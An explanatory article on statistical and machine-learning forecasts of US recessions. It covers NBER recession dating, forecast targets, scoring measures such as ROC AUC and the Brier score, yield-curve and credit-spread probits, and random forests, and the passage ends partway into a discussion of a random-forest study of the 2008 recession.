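# Machine-learning forecasts of US recessions: what tree ensembles and penalised regressions have achieved

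## What does a recession forecast predict, and how is it scored?

A recession forecast estimates the probability of a coming downturn. In the United States, the standard tool since the 1990s has been a probit regression, a small statistical model that converts the gap between long and short interest rates into a recession probability. Since about 2014, economists have compared it with machine-learning methods, mostly of two kinds. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the data. Penalised regressions are ordinary regressions with shrunken coefficients, which lets them include a hundred or more indicators without fitting noise. Both use monthly economic and financial data to produce a number between 0 and 1.

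Studies in this field report very different scores for fairly similar models. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to forecast, which months they covered, and which measure they used.

### Who decides what a recession is

US studies usually forecast recessions as dated by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The NBER keeps a chronology of peaks, where a recession starts, and troughs, where it ends. Its *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The fall must have some depth, spread and duration, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. This is why the committee counted the collapse of spring 2020 as a recession, though it lasted only two months.

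The committee watches six monthly series, which are real personal income without government transfers, payroll employment, employment as households report it, real consumer spending, real manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It has no formula for combining them, but in recent decades it has put most weight on income and payrolls.

Newspapers often define a recession differently, as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains why the committee rejects this rule. The committee dates recessions by month, considers how deep the fall is, and, when it uses quarterly output, gives equal weight to GDP and a second estimate built up from incomes. The 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so the newspaper rule would have missed it.

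"Recession" here also refers to the economy's direction, not its level. The committee put the end of the 2007–09 recession in June 2009, yet payrolls did not pass their old peak until May 2014. A model that still gave a high recession probability in 2010 because jobs were scarce would have been wrong by this standard.

The chronology from NBER (2023) has four recessions since 1990. By convention the peak month belongs to the expansion and the trough month to the recession, which gives lengths of 8, 8, 18 and 2 months. That makes 36 recession months out of the 420 from January 1990 to December 2024. The preceding thirty years had 59 out of 360. Most researchers do not do this counting themselves but download a ready-made series of ones and zeros, and here there is a small trap. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the series, under the title *NBER based Recession Indicators for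 the United States*, in several versions. One follows the committee's convention. Another version from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis includes the peak month, so each recession gains a month and the 36 become 40. (That series still stood at 0 in June 2026.)

### The predictors

Some predictors measure the real economy. Payroll employment counts the jobs on employers' books, industrial production measures the output of factories, mines and utilities, and jobless claims count new applications for unemployment insurance. Consumer sentiment comes from a University of Michigan survey of households. The other predictors come from financial markets. They are share prices, usually the S&P 500 index, and interest-rate spreads. The best-known spread is the term spread, which is the yield on 10-year Treasury debt minus the yield on 3-month Treasury bills. The yield curve is inverted when the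 term spread is negative.

These indicators differ in how closely they are tied to the committee's definition of a recession. Payrolls and industrial production are among the six series the committee reads, so a model that uses them to recognise a recession already under way is partly repeating the committee's own analysis. The committee normally gives jobless claims little weight, because the monthly employment figures are more reliable. Spreads and share prices are not on its list, so any information they carry about recessions does not come from the definition. The unemployment rate can start rising while activity is still growing, if growth is slower than usual. It rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% at the business-cycle peak that December.

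Many of the larger studies draw on one public collection, FRED-MD. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, say they built it because researchers had been assembling their own panels of 100 to 150 series. These researchers often used a subscription database whose licence barred them from sharing the data, so others could not repeat their work. Two people who started from the same raw figures could also end up with different data, because definitions change and someone has to decide how to join an old series to its replacement. With FRED-MD, the data staff of the St. Louis Fed took over that work. The dataset began with 134 monthly series going back to 1959, each with a recommended transformation, such as taking growth rates. It is free, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly updates and past vintages (the dataset as it stood on earlier dates) back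 to August 1999.

The Michigan sentiment series is only quarterly before November 1977, so researchers who need complete columns tend to drop it. Billakanti and Shin (2025) dropped it and three other series in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, leaving 122 of 126 predictors. Their "full" set therefore contains no consumer sentiment. Puglia and Tucker (2020) used only nine hand-picked predictors in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*.

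### Three different targets

Write $y_t = 1$ if month $t$ is a recession month and $y_t = 0$ if not. A forecaster standing in month $t$ can then aim at any of the following:

- recession now, $y_t$, which is less trivial than it sounds, since the data arrive late and the committee waits months before it announces a date;
- recession in one exact future month, $y_{t+h}$, where the horizon $h$ is usually 3, 6 or 12 months;
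- recession at any time in the next 12 months, which is 1 if at least one of $y_{t+1}, \dots, y_{t+12}$ is 1.

People often confuse the exact-month target with the 12-month window, because both sound like "a recession within a year". For a forecast made in June 2019, the right answer on the exact-month target at 12 months was "no", because June 2020 was already an expansion month, but the right answer on the 12-month window was "yes", because the window included the recession of March and April 2020. The same high probability would have counted as a false alarm in a study that used the first target and as a success in one that used the second.

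The choice also changes how rare the event is. A recession of $L$ months contributes $L$ ones to the exact-month target. It contributes $L + 11$ to the window, because the forecasts made in the year before it now count as well. For the recession of 2020 that is 13 months instead of 2. The share of ones in a sample is its base rate, and in the data of Puglia and Tucker it was 14.0% for a single month and 25.4% for the 12-month window. (They give the period as January 1972 to June 2019, though their 558 months reach back only to January 1973.)

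The choice of target can change a forecast's score even when the predictor stays the same. *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) compared two targets using the daily term spread from 1962 to 2021, with no fitted model, so only the target differed. It measured performance by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. At 12 months, the spread scored 0.86 on the exact-date target and 0.91 when the target was whether a recession would start at any time within the horizon. At 6 months, the scores were 0.77 and 0.90. Changing the target therefore raised the 6-month score by 0.13, a larger improvement than many new methods can offer.

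Lahiri and Yang also compared the two targets for each of the eight recessions. At 12 months, the exact-date target, which looks harder, gave the better result for 1973–75 and 1990–91. In 1973 the spread stayed negative well into a long recession. Those readings were right on the exact-date target, since the economy was still shrinking a year later, but wrong on the window target, since no new recession was about to start. Puglia and Tucker's window differs here because it stays at 1 during a recession.

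The right target depends on what the forecast is for. A central banker may want to know whether a recession will occur at all in the coming year, while an investor who wants to sell before a crash, but not a year before, needs the date. Scores on one target can't be compared with scores on the other.

### Testing on months the model has not seen

A flexible model can almost perfectly reproduce the recessions in the data used to fit it, but it may only have memorised them, so this is weak evidence that it can forecast others. Researchers therefore report out-of-sample results, which come from months they did not use to fit the model.

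The usual test design is an expanding window. Billakanti and Shin fit their model to data from 1960 to 1989 and forecast January 1990. They then add one month of data, refit the model and forecast the next month, continuing to the end of 2024. This produces 420 test forecasts, each based only on earlier months, as it would have been at the time.

The forecast horizon slightly tightens the limit on which data a model can be trained on. To learn a 12-month relationship, the model needs each month's indicators paired with the outcome a year later. A forecaster at the end of December 1989 has complete pairs only for indicators up to December 1988, because the outcomes for later months are not yet known. Code that includes those later pairs trains the model on information the forecaster could not have had.

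Choosing a model's settings can leak information in the same way. Most machine-learning methods require such choices, such as the strength of a penalty or the depth of a tree. If the researcher picks the values that work best on 1990–2024, those years no longer provide an independent test. Billakanti and Shin chose their penalty on the data before 1990 and then kept it fixed. Other researchers use cross-validation, holding out parts of the sample in turn, which can be unreliable when the months are in time order. Even with an expanding window, a model given today's revised figures for 1990 has better information than anyone had in 1990.

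### Scoring 420 months

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of the 420 months from 1990 to 2024 will be a recession month (the exact-month target). Of those months, 36 were in recession and 384 were not.

Accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, is close to useless here because a forecaster who predicts "no recession" every month is right in 384 of 420 months, or 91.4% of the time.

Now take an invented model that signals a recession in 68 months and is right in 30 of them.

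| | Recession month | Expansion month |
|---|---|---|
| Model signals recession | 30 (true positives, TP) | 38 (false positives, FP) |
| Model gives no signal | 6 (false negatives, FN) | 346 (true negatives, TN) |

Its accuracy is $(TP + TN)/420$, or 89.5%. By that measure the model is worse than the person who never looks at the data. Three other ratios are more informative:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{30}{36} = 83\%$$

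$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{38}{384} = 10\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{30}{68} = 44\%$$

Recall is the share of recession months that the model correctly signalled, here 83%. The false-positive rate is the share of expansion months in which it gave a false alarm, here 10%. Both figures look excellent, but precision, the share of signals that were right, is only 44%, so most of the signals were false alarms. This is because expansion months far outnumber recession months, and 10% of the former is more than 83% of the latter.

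Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If recall stays at 83% and the false-positive rate at 10%, but the base rate rises to the 25.4% of the 12-month window, precision rises to 74%.

Real data show the same pattern. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, used the daily term spread from 1962 to 2021 to predict whether a recession would start within 12 months. They counted a signal whenever the spread was at or below 0.91 percentage points, the cut-off with the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate. Recall was 92% and the false-positive rate 25%, but precision was 36%. Nearly two signals in three were false. (Some authors call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which invites the reader to think that only a quarter of the alarms were false.)

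All these ratios need a cut-off, since the models produce probabilities and somebody has to decide whether 30% counts as a signal. A lower cut-off finds more recession months and raises more false alarms. To avoid settling on one, researchers let the cut-off run through all its values and measure the area under the curve that results. For the ROC curve they plot recall against the false-positive rate, and for the precision–recall curve they plot precision against recall:

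$$\text{ROC AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}\; d(\text{false-positive rate}), \qquad \text{PR AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

The ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen recession month a higher number than a randomly chosen expansion month. Guessing scores 0.5 whatever the base rate. For the PR AUC, guessing scores the base rate itself, which is 0.086 in the 420 months. A PR AUC of 0.30 would be more than three times the chance level there, but barely above chance on a 12-month window with a base rate of 25.4%.

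The ROC AUC tends to make a model look better than it is, because it counts the many expansion months, most of which are easy to classify. If the invented model gave only two readings, "signal" and "no signal", its ROC AUC would be 0.87, even though 38 of its 68 alarms were false. I would still report the ROC AUC, since it is the more stable of the two measures when base rates differ, but not on its own.

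Both areas look only at the order in which a model ranks the months. Halve every probability and neither changes. To check the probabilities themselves, researchers use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability $\hat p_t$ and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\hat p_t - y_t)^2$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Billakanti and Shin offer 0.25 as a useful upper bound, the score of a forecaster who says 50% every month. That is a very easy standard to beat, because nobody who knows how rare recessions are would say 50%. A forecaster who always gives the base rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, and with 36 recession months in 420 that comes to $0.086 \times 0.914 = 0.078$. A model that cannot beat this score has done no better than a constant forecast, which contains no information about timing.

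The benchmark uses some hindsight, since nobody in 1989 knew the recession rate for the next 35 years. A forecaster who had always predicted the 1960–89 rate of 16.4% would have scored 0.084. That is close to the benchmark's score, and both are far below 0.25.

The invented model shows how the Brier score penalises overconfidence. If the model gives a 100% probability of recession for each signal and 0% otherwise, it receives the full penalty for 44 wrong months and scores 0.105, worse than the constant. If it gives 44% and 2% instead, matching how often recession months occurred in the two cases, it scores 0.054 with the same signals.

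The measures can disagree on real forecasts too. One of Billakanti and Shin's models is a logit with a ridge penalty (a penalised regression) on the standard FRED-MD predictors. On the exact-month target at 12 months, tested on 1990–2024, it had a ROC AUC of 0.753, a PR AUC of 0.170 and a Brier score of 0.121. It ranked months clearly better than chance, but its Brier score was much worse than that of the constant forecast, a failure that the ROC AUC alone would not reveal.

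The other three models in Billakanti and Shin's main comparison did better, but at 6 and 12 months they did not clearly beat a constant forecast of the base rate. The four models' Brier scores run from 0.082 to 0.096 at 6 months and from 0.087 to 0.121 at 12 months. All are above 0.078, the constant's score at the stated base rate of 36 recession months in 420. However, Billakanti and Shin name the series that includes peak months as their target, and their separate errors for recessions and expansions add up to the published totals only with about 40 recession months. The constant would then score 0.086, and three of the four models score slightly lower than that at 6 months, but none does at 12. One of their variants, XGBoost (a program for gradient boosting) on eight summary factors, reached 0.063 at 6 months, but the lowest score among all their variants at 12 months was 0.085. At 3 months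 all four main models beat both benchmarks, with scores from 0.049 to 0.069.

The benchmarks move with the target and the sample:

| Test months and target | Base rate | Accuracy of always "no" | PR AUC of guessing | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2024, one exact month | 8.6% | 91.4% | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| 558 months to June 2019, one exact month | 14.0% | 86.0% | 0.140 | 0.120 |
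| 558 months to June 2019, any of the next 12 months | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0.254 | 0.190 |

A Brier score of 0.12 is poor in the table's first row, no better than a constant forecast in the second and respectable in the third. The 36 recession months belong to four recessions, so the 420 months are not 420 separate trials. Half of the recession months fall in the recession that began after December 2007, so a model that happened to do well in that episode can score well on every measure in the table.

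## How well has the yield curve forecast recessions on its own?

The traditional benchmark is a probit with a single predictor, the term spread, and two coefficients. For a horizon of $h$ months it is

$$\Pr(y_{t+h}=1)=\Phi(\alpha+\beta S_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the term spread in percentage points and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The intercept $\alpha$ sets the probability when the spread is zero. The slope $\beta$ is negative, and its size determines how fast the probability rises as the spread falls. The researcher chooses the two values that make the recessions and expansions in the data most likely.

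In 1996 two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a table that lets anyone read off the result. Estrella and Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, fitted the model to quarterly data from 1960 to early 1995. Their target was a recession in one exact quarter, four quarters ahead. These are some of the entries:

| Term spread (percentage points) | Probability of recession four quarters later |
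|---|---|
| 1.21 | 5% |
| 0.76 | 10% |
| 0.22 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 25% |
| −0.17 | 30% |
| −0.82 | 50% |
| −1.46 | 70% |
| −2.40 | 90% |

The entries imply an $\alpha$ of about −0.67 and a $\beta$ of about −0.81. In the first quarter of 1981 the spread averaged −2.18, so the sum in brackets was $-0.67 + 0.81 \times 2.18 = 1.10$, which $\Phi$ converts to a probability of about 86% for a recession in the first quarter of 1982. The economy was in recession that quarter.

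The recession probability in this model does not jump when the spread turns negative, although commentators treat an inversion as an event. A fall in the spread from just above zero to −0.17 raises the probability only from 25% to 30%. The effect of a given fall depends on where it starts. A drop of one percentage point from 2.74, the average in the third quarter of 1994, raises the probability from 0.2% to about 2%, while a drop of similar size from 0.22 raises it from 20% to 50%.

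A probit with fixed coefficients and the spread as its only predictor ranks months exactly as the spread does, because $\Phi$ is an increasing function. Its ROC AUC therefore depends on the spread and the period, not on how well the model fits. Fitting changes only the size of the probabilities, and so the Brier score. With so few coefficients, the model can overfit past recessions very little.

### Why the curve should carry information

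A 10-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond. The spread is then

$$S_t \approx (\bar r^{\,e}_t - r_t) + TP_t$$

where $r_t$ is today's 3-month rate, $\bar r^{\,e}_t$ is the average rate investors expect, and $TP_t$ is the term premium.

The first part turns negative when the short rate is above the average level investors expect. One reason may be that the Federal Reserve has raised rates to slow the economy, in which case tight money helps cause the recession. Another may be that investors already foresee a downturn and expect the Fed to cut rates. Engstrom and Sharpe (2018), in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve*, lean towards the second explanation and call it "reverse causality". On that view, the curve predicts recessions only because bond prices reflect investors' forecasts,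 and an inversion does no harm itself.

The term premium complicates both explanations. Wright (2006), in *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions*, argued that a fall in the premium flattens the curve but also eases financial conditions, which should help growth. The simple probit has one coefficient for the whole spread, so a given flattening raises the estimated recession probability by the same amount, whatever caused it. Wright noted that Britain and Australia had kept growing even though their yield curves had sloped downward for some time.

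The link may also have changed over time. Chauvet and Potter (2001), in *Forecasting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, give several possible reasons: the curve may respond differently to monetary and other shocks, the Treasury had been buying back long-term debt, and the US economy had become steadier since 1984. The evidence for a change is mixed. In their data, a model with a break in January 1984 has a likelihood 1,000 times that of a model without one, but the break is not significant in a standard test that allows for persistent errors. Wright found no significant break either, but he suspected that with so few recessions his tests could miss even a large one. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, still lists the economic forces behind the curve's predictive power as disputed.

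### The record up to 2019

The case for the yield curve usually rests on counting the inversions that came before recessions. Estrella and Trubin wrote in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* (2006) that short-term rates had risen above long-term rates before each of the last six recessions, and the curve inverted again before the 2007–09 recession. This count leaves out the false alarms and the size of the forecast probabilities, both of which make the record less clear-cut. The readings below all come from probits with the term spread as the only predictor, but their targets differ, so a 40% probability in one row can be a stronger signal than a 50% probability in another.

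| Episode | Recession probability | Target and test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | Rose as much as before some recessions | One month, 12 months ahead, in sample (Chauvet and Potter) | Slow growth |
| 1973–75, 1980, 1981–82 | Above 50% | Same | Three recessions |
| 1990–91 | 25% | One quarter, four quarters ahead, out of sample (Estrella and Mishkin) | Recession |
| 1995 and 1998 | Nearly 50% | Any of the next four quarters, in sample (Wright) | No recession |
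| Second half of 2001 | About 40% | One month, 12 months ahead, out of sample (Chauvet and Potter) | Recession until November |
| Early 2006 | Over 50% | Any of the next four quarters, latest forecast (Wright) | No recession until after December 2007 |

Chauvet and Potter's sample contains seven full recessions between 1955 and 2000, and the simple probit put the probability of recession above 50% for only three of them. All three fell between 1973 and 1982, when interest rates and the spread moved far more than they have since.

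The yield curve's best-known weak forecast is of the 1990–91 recession. Estrella and Mishkin defend the model's 25% probability as a fairly strong signal, since its probabilities were typically below 10% in expansions. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who waited for 50% would have missed the recession, and the probability fell to 13% one quarter ahead. They offer two explanations for the weak signal. Tight monetary policy probably caused the three earlier recessions but played a much smaller part in this one, and the spread varied less by then, so a large inversion was less likely. They doubt that the recession's mildness explains the weak signal, because signals were also weak before the recessions of the 1950s, which were not mild.

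Estrella and Mishkin compared the yield spread's out-of-sample recession forecasts from 1971 onwards with those from a share-price index and two indexes of leading indicators, refitting each model every quarter. The leading indexes were generally better one quarter ahead, although one of them missed the 1990–91 recession completely. The spread was best at horizons of two quarters or more, and at six quarters the recession probabilities from the other three hardly moved. *What Predicts U.S. Recessions?* (Liu and Moench, 2014) cites research by Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams, who found that the spread predicted recessions better than professional forecasters did.

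The curve inverted again in May 2019, as Puglia and Tucker recorded at the time. A recession followed in 2020, but a pandemic caused it, so the inversion is hard to count as a successful forecast. By mid-2026, no recession had followed the long inversion of 2022 to 2024, which none of the tests in this section covers.

### Past values of the spread, and share prices

Liu and Moench fitted their probits to data from January 1959 to August 1985 and tested them on September 1985 to December 2011, a period with three recessions. The target was whether the economy would be in recession in one exact month. They began with the spread alone, added its value six months earlier, and then tried other predictors one at a time. The table gives the ROC AUC at each horizon, with the result for the whole period in the first row.

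| Predictors and period | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 1959–2011 (in sample) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Spread, 1985–2011 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Spread now and six months ago, 1985–2011 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Both, plus the best third predictor, 1985–2011 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

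At a 3-month horizon, the spread alone forecast recessions little better than chance. Adding its past value helped a great deal, probably because the yield curve often inverts a year or more before a recession, and the inversion may have faded by the time the recession is close. The past value made no significant difference at 12 months and lowered the score at longer horizons.

The first two rows also help show whether the link between the spread and recessions has changed. A one-predictor probit ranks months the same way whatever its coefficients, so the gap between these rows comes from the difference in period. In the later years, the spread forecast recessions worse at 3 and 6 months, about as well at 12, and much better at 18 and 24. Liu and Moench suggest that the spread's predictive power shifted around 1985. The pattern looks more like a longer lead time than a loss of information,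 but three recessions are limited evidence.

The results in the last row are somewhat inflated, because Liu and Moench tried more than two dozen candidates for the third predictor and report the ones that scored best on the test months themselves. The finding for the shorter horizons is still credible. The best addition at both 3 and 6 months was the annual return on the S&P 500, and Estrella and Mishkin (1996), in *Predicting U.S. recessions*, had already found share prices useful one to three quarters ahead.

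### The level of interest rates

Wright added the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed steers, on the reasoning that a flat curve is more worrying when the Fed is holding rates high than when long-term yields happen to be low. His target was a recession in any of the next $h$ quarters, and he fitted the models to 1964–2005. At four quarters the coefficients were −0.76 on the spread (sign reversed to match the definition used here) and 0.35 on the funds rate. If the model gives a 20% probability with a flat curve, a funds rate four points higher with the curve just as flat would raise the probability to about 71%.

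The second predictor also improved out-of-sample forecasts. For forecasts made from 1980 to 2005, it reduced the root mean squared error at four quarters from 0.37 to 0.34. Squaring these figures gives Brier scores of about 0.14 and 0.12. A constant forecast would score about 0.16 if, as Wright says, roughly one four-quarter period in five includes a recession. The second predictor did not help at six quarters. When Wright also included the inflation-adjusted funds rate, the errors were larger than with the spread alone at all three horizons he tested, so adding even one unhelpful predictor can erase a small model's advantage.

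Adding the funds rate to the simple model moved its probabilities in the right direction, lowering them in 1995 and 1998 and raising them before the 1990 recession. In early 2006 it reduced the probability from over 50% to about 20%, and no recession began in the next four quarters. Wright concluded that the flat curve did not seem to signal a sharp slowdown. This was right for that year, but an 18-month recession began after December 2007.

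High interest rates and recessions were both more common before the mid-1980s than after, so the funds rate might seem to predict recessions only because it separates the two eras. Wright tested this by letting the intercept change in 1984. The change was not significant, and the other coefficients stayed much the same.

### Credit markets

Corporate bonds pay more than Treasuries partly because companies may default. Favara, Gilchrist and colleagues (2016), in *Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium*, asked whether the rest of the gap predicts recessions. For each bond they take the yield above that of a risk-free security with the same cash flows, and use a regression to estimate how much of it reflects the firm's default risk and the bond's features. They average the actual and the predicted gaps across bonds, then subtract:

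$$EBP_t = S^{GZ}_t - \hat S^{GZ}_t$$

Here $S^{GZ}_t$ is the average credit spread and $\hat S^{GZ}_t$ is the part the regression explains. The remainder, the excess bond premium, measures how much investors charge for bearing credit risk beyond the losses they expect.

A probit model fitted to data from January 1973 to March 2016 estimated the probability of a recession at any time in the next 12 months. All of the credit spread's measurable predictive power came from the premium that remains after its default component is removed. A rise of half a percentage point in this premium was associated with a 15-percentage-point rise in the recession probability, while a fall of the same size in the term spread was associated with a rise of less than 5 percentage points.

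These are in-sample results, and the premium has also produced false alarms. It jumped in 2002 after a series of corporate accounting scandals, but no new recession followed. In February 2016 a probit using only the premium gave a recession probability of 55%, compared with a base rate of about 30%. Favara and colleagues reported in April that the probability had already dropped, and there was no recession. The premium's errors have different causes from the yield curve's, though, which is a good reason to use the two together.

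### A shorter spread

Engstrom and Sharpe also used Treasury yields, but replaced the long-term yield with a forward rate. Their near-term forward spread is the 3-month rate that current prices imply for six quarters from now, minus today's 3-month rate. They calculate the implied rate from two Treasury notes, one maturing in six quarters and the other in seven. This spread should mostly reflect what investors expect the Fed to do, and be less affected by the term premium on 10-year debt.

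They tested the near-term spread in probit models, using quarterly data from 1972 to early 2018, to predict whether a recession would start in the next four quarters. In a model that also included the 10-year minus 2-year spread, a one-standard-deviation fall in the near-term spread (about 0.8 percentage points) raised the probability of a recession by 35 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation fall in the longer spread raised it by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

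The result against the 10-year minus 3-month spread used here was much weaker. The two measures overlap so much that neither was significant when the model included both. The model also gave recession probabilities that were too high after the financial crisis, when the Fed held short rates near zero and its guidance kept the near-term spread close to zero too. Engstrom and Sharpe left those quarters out of the estimation. The near-term spread is a sensible alternative to the usual one, but the test does not show that it is a better benchmark.

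### Probits with a memory

The simple probit treats months as independent of one another, given the spread. Chauvet and Potter show that this assumption can produce large errors. They multiplied together the model's monthly probabilities of expansion for 1996 to 2000 and got an effectively zero chance of avoiding a recession over the whole period, but none occurred.

Their remedy was to model an unobserved state of the economy, $Y^*_t$, with a recession whenever it is zero or above:

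$$Y^*_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{t-12} + \theta Y^*_{t-1} + \sigma_n \varepsilon_t$$

The term with $\theta$ carries last month's state into this month, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\sigma_n$ lets the size of the shocks differ from one business cycle to the next. In sample, the improvement was large. The probability rose above 80% before each of the seven recessions, and there were no false alarms.

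The full model did less well at forecasting 2001. For the second half of that year, it put the chance of recession in a single month at about 18%, compared with about 40% from the simple probit, though a recession was under way until November. Its forecasts were probably worse than its fitted values partly because the fitted values use the official recession dates to estimate the previous month's state, which a forecaster looking a year ahead cannot do. Over a longer window the full model looked better, with about even odds of a recession by March 2002, but its 95% interval for the chance of continued expansion ran from 0.6% to 96%. It still forecast the 1990 recession poorly. Using data up to February 1990, it gave a 30% chance of a recession by February 1991. Using data up to March 1999, it gave a slightly higher chance, 34%, for the following year, when there was no recession.

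Kauppi and Saikkonen (2008), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions with Dynamic Binary Response Models*, used past recession months as predictors. They forecast one period ahead, fed the result back into the model, and repeated this until they reached the forecast horizon. This was more accurate than fitting a separate model for each horizon. But the NBER announces recession dates months late, so a forecaster often lacks the most recent values the model needs.

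### Which probit should machine learning have to beat?

How well the yield curve forecasts recessions depends on the horizon. At 3 months, the yield spread alone has a ROC AUC of 0.56 on Liu and Moench's test, which almost any model that includes share prices should beat. So a fair benchmark at 3 and 6 months includes the current spread, its value six months earlier and the annual return on the S&P 500.

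At 12 months the spread alone is a strong benchmark, and the case for a larger probit is less clear. Estrella and Mishkin found that beyond one quarter the spread typically did better out of sample by itself than with other variables. However, their work predates the excess bond premium, and Wright later found a gain from adding the funds rate. A spread-only probit and a second one with the funds rate and the excess bond premium would cover both possibilities. The dynamic models are harder to recommend as a benchmark because their best results rely on information that arrives too late.

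The benchmark also needs the same target, test months and refitting schedule as the model it is compared with. If a random forest gets a hundred indicators and the probit gets only the term spread, the forest may forecast better because of the extra data rather than the trees. Puglia and Tucker avoid this problem by giving the probit and the machine-learning methods the same sets of predictors, including the excess bond premium.

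## How do random forests forecast recessions, and how early did they warn?

In the yield-curve probit, a flat curve raises the recession probability by the same amount whether employers are adding or cutting jobs. A researcher who thinks the combination matters has to add it to the model. A decision tree can find such combinations in the data because it splits the months on one indicator, then splits each group again, perhaps on a different indicator.

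### Growing a tree

Take an invented group of 100 months, 16 of them in recession. A useful split would put most of the recession months on one side. The usual yardstick is Gini impurity, which for a group with a share $p$ of recession months is

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

This is the probability that, if two months are drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back), one is a recession month and the other is not. It is 0 when all the months are of the same kind and 0.5 when half are recession months. For the 100 months it is 0.269.

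Now split them by whether payrolls fell in the previous month. Suppose payrolls fell in 20 months, of which 12 were in recession, and held up in the other 80, of which 4 were. The impurity is 0.480 in the smaller group and 0.095 in the larger one. Weighted by size, that gives

$$\frac{20}{100}\times 0.480+\frac{80}{100}\times 0.095=0.172$$

so the split has lowered the impurity from 0.269 to 0.172. Raffinot (2016), in *Investing through Economic Cycles with Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes the search for the best split, which is plain brute force. The program sorts the months by each indicator in turn, tries every possible cut-off, and keeps the split that lowers impurity most. It then repeats the search inside each new group. The groups at the end are the leaves, and the forecast for a new month is the share of recession months in the leaf where it lands. After this one split,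 that would be 60% if payrolls had just fallen and 5% if they had not.

With a hundred indicators and a few hundred months of data, some split will nearly always separate any recession months still grouped with expansion months, if only by chance. A fully grown tree therefore reproduces its training data perfectly but forecasts new months badly. It is also unstable, because changing a few months of the training data can change the top split and every split below it.

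### From one tree to five hundred

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001 to deal with this instability. The recipe is short:

1. Draw as many months as the training data contain, at random and with replacement. Some months come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Grow a tree on that sample, but at each split consider only a random subset of the indicators. The usual number is the square root of the total, so 11 out of 122.
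3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Run the new month through every tree and average the results.

The averaging steadies the forecast because the trees make different mistakes. If each tree's forecast has variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecasts of any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

With 500 trees the second term almost vanishes, but adding trees does not shrink the first. At a correlation of 0.3, the forest keeps about 30% of a single tree's variance. The random subsets reduce this correlation. Without them, most trees would start with the same strong indicator, such as payrolls, and would be too alike for averaging to help much.

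A random forest can't forecast a value above the highest or below the lowest in its training data, because each leaf's forecast is a mean of past outcomes, as Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) point out in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*. A forest that forecasts GDP growth therefore can't predict a rate lower than the worst it was trained on. Recession probabilities lie between 0 and 1 anyway, but a forest that forecasts them can't respond to how far an indicator goes beyond its past range. A fall in payrolls ten times worse than any on record goes into the same leaf as the worst earlier fall and gets the same probability. This can also be a safeguard, since extreme values may cause a linear regression to produce an absurd forecast.

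The resampling in step 1 treats months as independent, but recession months come in runs. If a tree's sample leaves out October 2008, it probably includes September or November, whose figures are similar. The left-out month is therefore a weak test of the tree, and a score computed on left-out months will overstate the forest's accuracy.

The resampling also does not much vary which recessions each tree learns from. The chance that a sample misses every month of a given eight-month recession is about $e^{-8}$, or 1 in 3,000. Practically every tree has learned from the same handful of recessions, so agreement among 500 trees does not indicate how the forecast would change if history had contained different ones.

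One remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive months, as *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) does. In *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025), Zhang, Lu and Zheng object that blocks still break up long-run dependence, and that trees grown without resampling are too similar. They keep the whole series and give each observation a random weight in each tree. Their method had the lowest error of those they compared in forecasting daily COVID-19 cases in Britain. For recessions, though, independent monthly weights would leave nearly every episode in every tree, whereas blocks longer than a recession would leave some out.

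### Did a forest see 2008 coming?

Nyman and Ormerod (2016) make the boldest claim of early warning. In *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, they concluded that a random forest could have predicted in late 2007 that a serious downturn would occur in the first half of 2009.

Their forest used four predictors: the 3-month Treasury bill rate, the 10-year Treasury yield, the quarterly change in the S&P 500, and the ratio of private debt to GDP. They chose these based on monetary theory before looking at any correlations, and used the software's default settings for the forest. Both were good decisions because they rule out tuning on the test period.

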